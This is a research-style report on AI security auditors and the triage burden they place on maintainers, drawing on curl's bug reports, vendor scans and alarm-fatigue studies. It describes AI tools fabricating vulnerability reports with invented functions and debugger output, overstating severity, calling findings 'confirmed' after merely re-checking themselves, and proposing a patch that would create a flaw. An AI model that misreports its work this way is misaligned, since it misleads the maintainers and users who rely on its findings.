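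The record shows that Claude rates flaws as more severe than the people who review them do, especially when it calls a flaw Critical. Missing information explains at least some of the difference. It is not yet known whether Claude exaggerates more than a human auditor would.

### What would settle it

A fair comparison would have people and models rate the same flaws. Researchers could randomly select findings at every severity level, including some discovered by human auditors, and remove the existing ratings. Experienced human auditors and the models would then rate each flaw independently, using the same code and written report.

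AI and human ratings should be compared against the same reference. A panel familiar with each project and how it is normally deployed could choose the CVSS metrics, using one version throughout, without knowing which ratings came from a model. Maintainers would bring valuable knowledge to the panel, but they shouldn't decide alone. Publishing every rater's metrics as well as the final scores would show whether an inflated rating came from the assumed damage, the privileges required or something else.

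A second round could separate exaggeration from missing knowledge by giving new groups of raters each project's security policy and a description of a normal installation. Suppose that in the first round both people and models rated flaws half a level too high on average. If the documents brought the average error close to zero for both groups, missing knowledge would explain nearly all of it. If the documents corrected the people's ratings but left the models' almost unchanged, the models would be making a mistake that people don't.

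As an easier first step, Anthropic could use its existing records to compare severity ratings for flaws that both a firm and a maintainer have rated. If the firms also rated these flaws as far more severe than the maintainers did, much of the gap that VulnCheck found would reflect a general difference between outsiders and maintainers. The comparison would be reliable only for flaws that the firms had rated without first seeing Claude's answer.

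## What false and overstated reports cost the people who check them

Someone has to check every finding that reaches a software project, including the wrong ones. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published unusually detailed figures on this work on his blog and in a weekly email. They cover how many reports the project receives, how many are real and how long they take to check.

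### The bug bounty before and after AI

In April 2019 curl opened a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report vulnerabilities, on the HackerOne platform. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg's blog. The team confirmed 73 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and 92 (19%) as ordinary bugs. Another 311 (65%) were neither, and one was still open.

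Two-thirds of the reports were worthless, but Stenberg did not consider this much of a problem because the team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes. Good reports took longer. The median time from receiving a report to deciding that it described a security problem was 36 hours, and then the team and the reporter had to agree on a severity.

Reporters normally rated a flaw several degrees worse than the team did, and persuading them to accept a lower rating could take a lot of reasoning. They had a financial reason to rate flaws high, since a Low flaw paid about $500 and a High one almost $5,000. The team rated only three of the 73 vulnerabilities High and none Critical. This account of reporters' ratings is one maintainer's impression, and he gives no counts, but it suggests that human reporters overstate severity too.

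Invented reports, which Stenberg calls "AI slop", became common in 2025. In one example from his talks, the vulnerable function did not exist, the crash never happened and the debugger output was fabricated. By July 2025 about 20% of submissions were slop, and only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be vulnerabilities. In slides from February 2026, Stenberg estimated that 30–70% of submissions were slop and noted that the exact rate was hard to assess. The range is wide partly because some reporters hid their use of AI and others made similar mistakes without it.

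Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At that rate, the eight reports that arrived in one week that summer would have taken 12 to 96 hours. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl. In one December week, Stenberg counted twelve submissions on HackerOne and confirmed none of them.

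The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted bad reports, but HackerOne's figures for the previous year showed no meaningful increase at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Money therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Slop reports continued at first, and Stenberg mentioned in a 12 February email that some had already reached the project's new inbox on GitHub. curl returned to HackerOne in March without offering rewards, and the slop soon almost disappeared. Models were improving at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the change came from ending the payments.

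### More reports, and better ones

In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now involved AI and that most were of very high quality. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%. But he wrote in an email on 18 April that a new report was arriving about every 20 hours.

| Period | Reports per week | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Slop |
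|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 1.7 | 15% | 19% | Not given |
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% | Not given | 20% |
| April 2026 | 8.4 | 15–16% | 43% | Very little |

The 43% is an average for 2026 up to early November, because Stenberg gives no separate figure for April.

The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities was about the same in April 2026 as before 2025, but the team had five times as many reports to judge. About seven a week were not vulnerabilities, compared with 1.4 a week in the bounty's first years and 1.9 in the first half of 2025. The team therefore had more wrong claims to check than in early 2025, when it was receiving low-quality reports, even though the reports had improved.

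The flow of reports kept growing. In his email of 24 October, Stenberg described a weekend and several following days when about ten reports arrived each day. Even at 1.5 hours per report, the lowest of his 2025 estimates, the team would have needed 15 hours a day to check them. Slides from that month's talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe the usual report as polished and technically correct but "often wrong about security". Each report takes hours to days to process, and the better ones take longer.

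Checking these reports also keeps maintainers from other work. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg recalls that the maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed code changes that had been waiting, filled gaps in the documentation and took time off. Paying customers still had support during the pause, but no other company bought a contract to get it.

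The curl team later gave up some secrecy to reduce its workload. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from 26 October people should report Low and Medium flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of submissions over the previous few years had been below High severity. Stenberg acknowledges that the policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Too many reports can therefore make users a little less safe, even if the team eventually judges every report correctly.

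### From five "confirmed" flaws to one

In May 2026 curl received a report from a scan that someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview had run on the project's behalf. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The model had checked each candidate again by reading the source code, so "confirmed" meant only that it had reached the same conclusion a second time.

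The security team spent several hours on the five findings. Three were false alarms that described behaviour curl's documentation already warns about, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a Low-severity vulnerability.

The same report described about twenty other bugs without calling them vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model was much better at finding faults in curl than at deciding which ones threatened security. Five findings are too few to give a general rate, and curl was a difficult target because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer real flaws to find.

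A larger batch produced a similar pattern. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free scanning service that curl had joined, sent the project an email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 | 2% |

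The last finding called correct code wrong and proposed a patch that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

Of the scanner's findings, 91% described real problems and 11% described vulnerabilities. The curl project had recently raised its threshold for a Low rating, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

Comparing severity ratings would miss most of this overstatement. The scanner rated 44 of the findings Low and one Medium, but the team rated only the five it confirmed as vulnerabilities. The two ratings match for four of those five, so the comparison would show 80% exact agreement. It would leave out the 36 ordinary bugs, each of which the scanner placed at least one step too high.

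Still, the team couldn't safely ignore the service. In September an Anthropic employee had used it to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. According to a post on daniel.haxx.se, the team rated the flaw High instead of Critical because an attack would need several unlikely conditions. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks.

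### Why a plausible report costs more to reject

One false report about the invoice application might describe a buffer overflow in `decrypt_invoice`, a function that doesn't exist. A maintainer can refute it by searching for the name. Another false report might repeat the familiar finding on `export_invoice`, supported by a test that calls the function directly.

A maintainer can refute the first report by finding one false statement in it. In the second, everything but the conclusion may be true, and to refute the conclusion the maintainer has to rule out every way past the router's check.

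Stenberg had noticed this difference by 2024. The worse a report was, the faster the team could dismiss it, but a long, well-presented argument for a false claim could take a long time to debunk. AI also gives the team more to read. In December 2025, Stenberg noted a report of 736 lines. He now asks reporters to begin with a short paragraph, written themselves, that explains the problem and the harm it could cause.

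Maintainers also take a larger risk when they skim plausible reports. They can fairly safely judge reports at a glance when nearly all the ones that look bad are bad. In 2026 about 58% of curl's reports described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, up from 35% before 2025, so the team has more reason to read each one carefully.

Suppose 100 false reports arrive, 80 of them absurd and 20 plausible. One person dismisses each absurd report in five minutes, and three people spend 30 minutes each on every plausible one.

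| Type | Reports | Minutes each | Total hours | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 80 | 5 | 6.7 | 18% |
| Plausible | 20 | 90 | 30 | 82% |

A filter that caught every absurd report would remove 80% of the false alarms but save only 18% of the work. The gap between those two percentages may be smaller, because Stenberg's estimate of 30 minutes to three hours per person came from a complaint about slop, and some of that slop was convincing enough to take hours.

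### Evidence from other projects

curl's trouble with slop in 2025 was worse than average by HackerOne's figures, but the later rise in good reports was widespread. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, a social network, whether other projects were seeing it, people from 27 of them confirmed that they were, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Django and Ruby. Ruby had been among the projects with no meaningful increase the year before. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who were struggling may have been more likely to answer.

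Patch the Planet, a programme run by the security firm Trail of Bits, publishes counts across 70 codebases. Its dashboard shows 2,036 potential bugs reported and gives each a status:

| Status | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Reported + confirmed" | 1,357 | 67% |
| Fix open | 213 | 10% |
| Fix merged | 466 | 23% |

The 1,357 reports in the first row are probably those with no fix yet, including any that maintainers rejected, because the three rows add up to exactly 2,036 and that total includes reports that projects closed during triage. Their 67% share of the total is therefore probably not the precision. The firmest evidence of acceptance is the 466 merged fixes, or 23% of the total. True precision could be much higher, since many projects may not have reviewed their reports yet.

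One kind of fault can also create a lot of triage work. Dozens of entries on the list are reports that a malformed packet in some protocol stops a capture in Scapy, a tool for capturing and building network packets. One entry about partial TLS record headers is rated High, while another with almost the same title is rated Medium. Someone has to decide whether such entries are duplicates and which rating is right.

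A Trail of Bits engineer also spent a week examining curl in a collaboration with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. By 12 June, Stenberg's team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

### Putting a price on triage

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* prices the checking of a single scan. Contrast used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a simple setup to scan a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in model fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated High. Contrast assumed that a security engineer costs $72 an hour and needs 30 minutes per finding:

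```text
3,560 findings × 0.5 hours × $72 = $128,160
```

That is 1,780 hours of work, which would cost about 400 times the model fees. The total is an estimate that depends heavily on its assumptions, and no engineer spent those hours. Contrast sells a competing approach that watches applications as they run, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

| Assumption | Findings checked | Minutes each | Labour |
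|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast's example | 3,560 | 30 | $128,160 |
| Check only the High findings | 1,000 | 30 | $36,000 |
| Dismiss every finding quickly | 3,560 | 5 | $21,360 |
| Have a panel of AI models filter first | 2,560 | 30 | $92,160 |
| Three people spend 30 minutes each | 3,560 | 90 | $384,480 |

The rate in the panel row comes from another of Contrast's tests, in which three models voted on 523 findings. They confirmed 14.9% and marked 57% for further analysis, so an engineer could skip the other 28% or so. When Contrast's engineers reviewed the results, half of the remaining findings were still false.

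Even the lowest cost in the table is 68 times that of the scan. That figure assumes someone can judge a finding in five minutes, which is realistic only when the code that settles the question is nearby. In one of Contrast's examples, the scanner reported a Critical SQL injection where the text inserted into the query was a fixed constant defined a few lines away. Contrast also lists permission checks enforced at a higher layer as a cause of false alarms, and those take longer to find.

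The labour cost per real flaw would be more useful, but Contrast doesn't give the scan's precision, the share of findings that are real. At $36 per finding, each real flaw would cost about $257 if 14% of findings are real, the rate that Claude Code reached in Semgrep's 2025 test, or $3,600 if only 1% are. Either amount could be worth paying for a flaw that exposes every customer's data, but could be wasted on one that nobody can exploit.

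Contrast also tried a more careful scan with specialised agents. From partial results, it estimated that a full scan would cost $65,000–150,000, including $43,000–107,000 in model fees. Much of the spending would shift from engineers' time to model fees, so falling model prices would make this approach more attractive.

Repeating a scan can produce new findings to check even if the code hasn't changed. When Contrast ran its simple setup three times on a smaller application, only 6 of roughly 35 distinct findings appeared every time. Two findings dropped from Critical to High between runs.

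### False records that reach the public

If a maintainer rejects a false report, no one else has to deal with it. But if the report becomes a public vulnerability record, everyone who relies on those records may have to.

*AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog investigated 55 CVE records from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake records still reached the National Vulnerability Database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. The fake flaws included six supposedly critical ones in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Because all 55 records came from one repository, they don't show what share of public records are false.

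Companies use scanners that compare their installed software with these records, and even a genuine record can lead to pointless work. Stenberg describes a meeting with IT staff at a large US power company whose scanner had flagged a copy of curl's library on a Windows machine. The staff asked the curl team to upgrade the library, but another application had installed it, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

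If 1,000 companies each spent 15 minutes on a record of an invented flaw, they would lose 250 hours in total, far more than the 12 hours at the top of Stenberg's range for rejecting a report. Constantin thinks AI agents that repair code are the most likely to be fooled. An agent told to repair a nonexistent flaw could damage working code.

Overstated vulnerability records also create work for users, who have to respond to flaws that were never likely to affect them. Stenberg complains that AI tools find combinations of curl's options that misbehave but that no real application would use. He would like to dismiss all Low-severity flaws, but the CVE system has an appeals process, and another organisation would issue a record if curl refused one for a genuine vulnerability.

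### Whether false reports are still the main burden

Maintainers disagree about the main problem with this work. In January 2026, Stenberg said that time spent on slop was completely wasted and that it was exhausting his team. By October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), he called the reports typically correct but much too wordy, and his main complaint was now how many there were.

Filippo Valsorda, a former head of security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers once owed reporters a prompt answer because reporters offered rare insight and kept it confidential until a fix was ready. Now anyone, including maintainers and attackers, can get similar findings from a language model. The scarce work is deciding which findings are real, and he thinks outsiders the project doesn't already trust can't help much with that. He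 first thought curl's July pause went too far, but within days he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

curl's numbers mostly support the view that false reports are no longer the largest part of the load. At April's rate of 8.4 reports a week, a perfect filter for reports that describe no problem at all would remove about 3.5. The team would still have 4.9 a week, nearly three times the total it received before 2025. If reporters also sent ordinary bugs straight to the public bug tracker, only about 1.3 a week would need the security team. For curl, an auditor that could distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities would save more work than one that never invented a fault.

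Valsorda also claims that a project's security inbox contains about the same proportion of useful material as a model's raw output. For curl, the proportions of confirmed vulnerabilities were close, at 11% of OSS Scanner's findings and 15–16% of the reports submitted in April. But 91% of the scanner's findings were real problems of some kind, compared with about 58% of the reports. These figures come from different months, and the team raised its standard for a vulnerability in between.

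A Netty maintainer in GitHub's pilot described a different bottleneck, a shortage of time to fix flaws. Stenberg finds that fixes are usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem, but real bugs need work even when they aren't vulnerabilities. Eleven of the 41 real problems in OSS Scanner's batch were still waiting for a fix nearly two weeks after the email.

Outsiders can still make some of the judging easier. According to Stenberg, AI-written reports now often include a good reproducer, a script that triggers the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. A team can confirm a serious flaw quickly when the evidence demonstrates the whole attack, as it did in the September report. But most reproducers show only that a fault exists, so maintainers must still work out whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

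## How people respond to frequent false alarms

False reports take hours of maintainers' time, and a run of them may also change how maintainers treat the next report, which could be real. After many false alarms, people respond to alarms more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it, *Cry Wolf*, in 1984. Much of the evidence since then comes from laboratory simulations, air traffic control and hospitals.

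*False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a University College London briefing, states that people who understand why an alarm was false will usually respond just as readily to the next one. It also states that if most warnings about a hazard turn out to be false, they become less effective at getting people to act in advance.

### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

When people can't tell true alarms from false ones, they often answer only some of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded at roughly the rate at which they expected alarms to be true, a pattern called probability matching. Someone who expected a quarter of the alarms to be true would answer about a quarter of them. The other 10% or so answered either nearly every alarm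 or almost none.

Probability matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look the same. Suppose a share *p* of them is true, and a person matches this by answering a share *p* at random. They will be right *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the time. If *p* is 0.25, that is 62.5%, whereas someone who ignored every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If a missed alarm could kill someone, the person should answer every alarm. Each extra alarm answered at random brings the same expected gain or loss as the one before, so either answering all of them or answering none is always at least as good as answering some.

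### When people can check the alarm

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alarms when they can check whether each alarm is true. In four experiments, 256 people ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers and showed a red light if it detected a fault and a green light if it didn't. Participants had five seconds to respond to each light, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one.

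In every condition, the system detected 80% of the faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of the good ones, so an alarm doubled the odds that a container was faulty. The researchers varied only how common faults were. When about 5% of containers were faulty, 10% of the alarms were true, and when about 82% were faulty, 90% were true. An AI auditor's precision likewise falls in a program with few flaws, even if it judges each function as well as it does in other programs.

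Each experiment had five groups, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. The table shows how the 10% group behaved.

| Experiment | People in all five groups | Checking an alarm | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | Answered about 16% of alarms in the second half |
| 2 | 80 | Took about 8 seconds | Checked most alarms, and nobody ignored 90% or more |
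| 3 | 60 | Took about 14 seconds | Checked most alarms, though one person ignored over 80% |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with an extra task to do | Ignored most alarms, and 3 of 12 people ignored over 90% |

When people could not check whether an alarm was true, they used different strategies. In the first experiment, 35 participants received alarms that were true half the time or less. Sixteen of them ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Those who answered some usually answered more than probability matching would predict.

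Letting participants check alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, participants whose alarms were 90% false responded correctly to 98% of them. Those whose alarms were 90% true were right only 87% of the time, because they often trusted the red light without checking. But checking took time from the other task, completing chemical orders. Participants in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed an average of 60.5 orders, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment.

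Adding a third task brought much of the cry-wolf effect back. It also made the group whose alarms were 70% true more trusting, and they now acted on most alarms without checking. An overloaded maintainer might similarly accept findings from a precise auditor too readily. That would be a mistake with a finding like the one curl received, which came with a patch that would have created the vulnerability the finding described.

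People were also more afraid of missing a fault than of responding to a false alarm. In the second experiment, participants often acted on alarms that were 90% likely to be true but rarely ignored alarms that were 90% likely to be false, even though both choices carried the same 10% risk of error and the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made a missed fault seem worse. If maintainers feel the same way about security reports, they will spend a lot of time on false alarms before they start to ignore any.

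### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. A maintainer complies with an AI auditor by acting on its findings, and relies on it by leaving a module alone because the auditor found nothing there. In the simplest theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and missed problems reduce only reliance.

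Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this theory on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report whose journal version followed in 2007. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a difficult gauge for system failures. One group had no alarm to help them. The others had an alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. In the 80 main trials, which included 40 failures, the alarm prone to false alarms caught every failure but also sounded falsely 32 times. The alarm prone to misses never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the failures.

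The students with frequent false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect alarm and 0.37 for those with the miss-prone alarm. The group with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same failures, so students responded more slowly with an alarm that often sounded falsely than with none.

These students kept paying attention to the alarms. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, which suggests that they were checking the gauge before they answered. But they were worse than the students with no alarm at telling failures from normal readings.

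False alarms also reduced reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured how far the students let the target drift in the first few seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone system and 182 with the miss-prone one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The averages for the other two groups were 98 and 131. The frequent false alarms seem to have made students watch the gauge even while the alarm was silent, though they had no reason to, since their alarm never missed a failure.

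There are several possible reasons. The alarms may have broken the students' concentration. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may have damaged trust in the whole system. Or the students may have been watching the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. Each group had only eight students, and the researchers excluded one from the miss-prone group, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

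Manzey and colleagues found no such effect of false alarms on reliance. When the alarm system missed few faults, their participants trusted the green light even if most red lights were false. However, they hadn't designed their experiments to look for one, and they cite Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* among the studies that conflict with their result.

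Relying less on an AI code auditor's clean results might do little harm. In Semgrep's 2026 test, models given only a prompt found about a tenth of the known flaws, so a clean result does not prove that a module is safe.

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Some of the best evidence against a universal cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers, whose systems warn them when two aircraft may come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed the flight paths around 495 real-world alerts, 45% of which were false. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58%.

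Control centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at these centres responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could follow the traffic themselves and didn't need the alert to notice most conflicts. They relied on the system more for conflicts that were hard to visualise.

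Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reached the same conclusion from 497 alerts at five facilities. The two papers report nearly the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Controllers had a mixed response to a much worse alert system. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts issued over 11 months in West African upper airspace. Experienced controllers judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases, the system had picked up one aircraft with two kinds of sensor, shown it as two aircraft and warned that they were about to collide. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft.

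The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while seven simply suppressed the alerts. Nineteen reported a heavier workload, and ten said the false alerts made them less aware of the traffic. The survey relied on the controllers' own accounts, and only two alerts were true, too few to show how well controllers would respond to a real danger. No accident or reportable incident occurred, perhaps because controllers had other alerts that worked.

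The system issued fewer than one of these alerts a day for the whole airspace, which seems too few to exhaust anyone through volume alone. The seven controllers who suppressed the alerts had probably learned that they were nearly always wrong.

### No settled limit on false alarms

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 12 studies that compared people working with and without an imperfect automated aid. Aids tended to help if they were right more than about 65% of the time, but this limit is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. The researchers found no statistically reliable link between an aid's benefit and its false-alarm rate or precision.

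False alarms may still be harmful, because 12 varied studies could easily fail to detect a real effect. The 65% figure is also hard to apply, since it gives an aid credit for correctly staying silent. The first auditor in the opening section's table made 50 findings, 35 of them false, and missed five real flaws. If it examined 10,000 functions and each counts as one decision, it was right 99.6% of the time, though only 30% of its findings were real. Without credit for correct silence, it was right in 15 of 55 cases, or 27%.

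Rein and colleagues had the same problem evaluating a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The tool passed the 65% test when they counted every correct silence and failed when they counted none. They concluded that a correct silence should count only if it gives the controller useful information. By that rule, an AI auditor might get credit for not flagging a function that looked dangerous but was protected elsewhere, but not for staying silent about thousands of functions that nobody would have suspected.

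### Intensive-care monitors

Alarms are far more frequent in hospitals. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients at a San Francisco medical centre over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). They counted 2,558,760 alarms, including silent text messages. The audible alarms alone averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

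Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Similarly, a code auditor can report a real bug that is of no use to an attacker.

Some of the noise came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer had set the monitors to report atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, with a silent message, but the hospital had changed this to a beep. A patient with a persistent irregular rhythm could set it off repeatedly. Drew and colleagues recommended sounding the beep only when the rhythm starts or stops.

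The study counted alarms rather than the staff's responses, so it can't show how often nurses ignored a true alarm. The paper describes a patient who died at another hospital after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Hospitals can prevent many of these alarms. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a study by Clemenson and Tellson in which adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15% cut alarms that needed no action by 43%, without compromising patients' safety.

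Training nurses may help too, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observers recorded 694 alarms before a training programme and 522 after it. The share of false alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9%, or from about 552 alarms to 255. But true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Better alarm management doesn't easily explain that rise, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period. The drop in total alarms also doesn't prove that nurses respond better to those that remain.

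### Telling fatigue from good judgement

Researchers often blame alert fatigue when people dismiss many alerts, but rarely say how to recognise it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts for doctors. Only one review gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Only three recorded whether doctors had been right to dismiss the alerts.

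The number of alerts may not be a reliable measure of fatigue. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally expect more alarms to cause more fatigue, but lack evidence of how strong the link is. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. The sample was small, so this is only weak evidence against an effect of exposure to alarms.

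Ray and colleagues suggest looking at which alerts people dismiss. In a study of outpatient prescriptions that they discuss, doctors' dismissals were most often wrong for warnings about dangerous drug combinations, although doctors dismissed some other kinds of alert more often. Tired doctors would presumably have dismissed every kind at a similar rate. These doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of drug combinations, in which case a clearer warning would help more than fewer warnings.

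A maintainer might leave a report on `export_invoice` unopened for any of three reasons. The maintainer may be fatigued, because many earlier reports have made them less attentive even to reports that deserve attention. They may be reasonably discounting the report, because the last 20 from the same auditor all overlooked the router and they expect this one to do the same. Or they may have three free hours this week and 12 reports to read, and would leave some unopened even if all of them were correct.

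Records of who opened which reports could help distinguish these reasons. If a maintainer opens 90% of the reports from an accurate auditor but only 20% from an inaccurate one, that suggests discounting. If the maintainer is opening only 40% of each a few months later, fatigue or lack of time is more likely. If the rates recover as soon as a colleague takes over half the queue, lack of time is more likely than fatigue.

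Ray and colleagues propose a similar test for doctors. They would measure how often doctors respond appropriately to alerts, then look for a lasting decline that other causes, such as a heavier workload, don't explain. Nobody has yet validated this measure.

Discounting a report is reasonable when the expected benefit of checking it doesn't justify the time required. If a report has a 2% chance of describing a real flaw, and that flaw would cause $1,000 of damage, checking it is worth about $20 on average. A maintainer who would need an hour to check it can reasonably skip it. If the flaw could expose every customer's invoices, the same 2% chance would justify hours of work.

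But people can keep discounting an auditor's reports after this is no longer justified. A maintainer who has stopped opening the reports won't notice when they improve, as the reports to curl did between 2025 and 2026. Opening a small random sample would reveal the change and take little time.

Each cause needs a different remedy. A more precise auditor gives maintainers less reason to discount its findings, but it does little to help a maintainer who has no time to read even the correct ones. That maintainer needs fewer reports, quicker checks or more help.

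### From alarms to written reports

These experiments and field studies tested people's responses to lights, sounds and on-screen messages. Security reports differ from these alarms in ways that should weaken some effects and strengthen others.

curl received about one report every 20 hours in April 2026, whereas an intensive-care bed produced an audible alarm about every eight minutes. Nurses may stop noticing a sound they hear all day, but a maintainer is much less likely to stop noticing reports. Maintainers also have days to answer, so the delay of about a second that Dixon and colleagues measured doesn't matter to them.

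The red lights in the chemical plant all looked the same, but a report also contains an argument, which maintainers can use to decide which reports to check. Suppose 100 reports arrive, 30 describe real flaws, and a maintainer has time to check only 30. Choosing at random would catch nine of the real flaws on average. Choosing the reports that demonstrate a complete attack from outside the application should catch more. However, a persuasive argument for a false claim takes longer to refute than a false red light.

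The effect of checking should carry over best to code audits, because it doesn't depend on the form of the alarm. People kept responding to very unreliable alarms when they could check them and weren't too busy. But the chemical plant's check took seconds and always gave the right answer, while a maintainer may need hours to trace every route to a function and may still overlook one. When Manzey and colleagues lengthened the check from 8 to 14 seconds, people checked only slightly less often, but that is weak evidence of how they would respond to a check that takes an afternoon. An auditor could shorten the check by listing the routes it found and the protection it looked for on each one.

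Familiarity with the code may also help people cope with false alarms. Controllers who could see the traffic for themselves withstood a high rate of false alerts, and maintainers who know their application's router are in a similar position. A new maintainer, or a company auditing software it didn't write, would depend more on the auditor's reports.

Mackie's point about explanations suggests another inexpensive measure. If an auditor has raised 20 false alarms because it missed `require_admin`, its developers could tell the maintainers what went wrong and what they have changed. The explanation would have to be true, since maintainers would soon notice if the mistake came back. Correcting one fault can also prevent many false alarms. In West Africa, 258 of the 313 false alerts came from the system's failure to match the signals from its two kinds of sensor.

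When people can't check an alarm and missing a real danger would do great harm, Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule for how to respond. Airline pilots, for example, normally have to obey the alarm that warns of a collision with another aircraft. Software maintainers can usually check a finding, so they don't need to act on every one. They could still require a second person to examine any warning that a developer rejects, as Tencent does. That makes it harder for one person to discard a real flaw by mistake, but it adds work for a team that may already be short of time.

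## Whether to tune AI reviewers for fewer false alarms or fewer misses

Developers can set an AI reviewer to report only problems it is nearly certain of, or everything it suspects. A stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how common the problems are and who checks the reports. Developers face the same choice when AI systems review code that other AI systems wrote, or decide which actions an agent may take.

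### A threshold for reporting

Suppose a suspicion has probability *p* of being real. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Reporting the suspicion has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Reporting is the cheaper choice when:

```text
(1 − p) × F < p × M
          F < p × (F + M)
          p > F / (F + M)
```

If a false alarm takes two hours to check and a missed flaw does damage worth 200 hours of work, the threshold for reporting is 2/202, or about 1%, so a suspicion that is 98% likely to be wrong is still worth reporting. For a minor flaw that would do only eight hours' worth of damage, the threshold is 20%.

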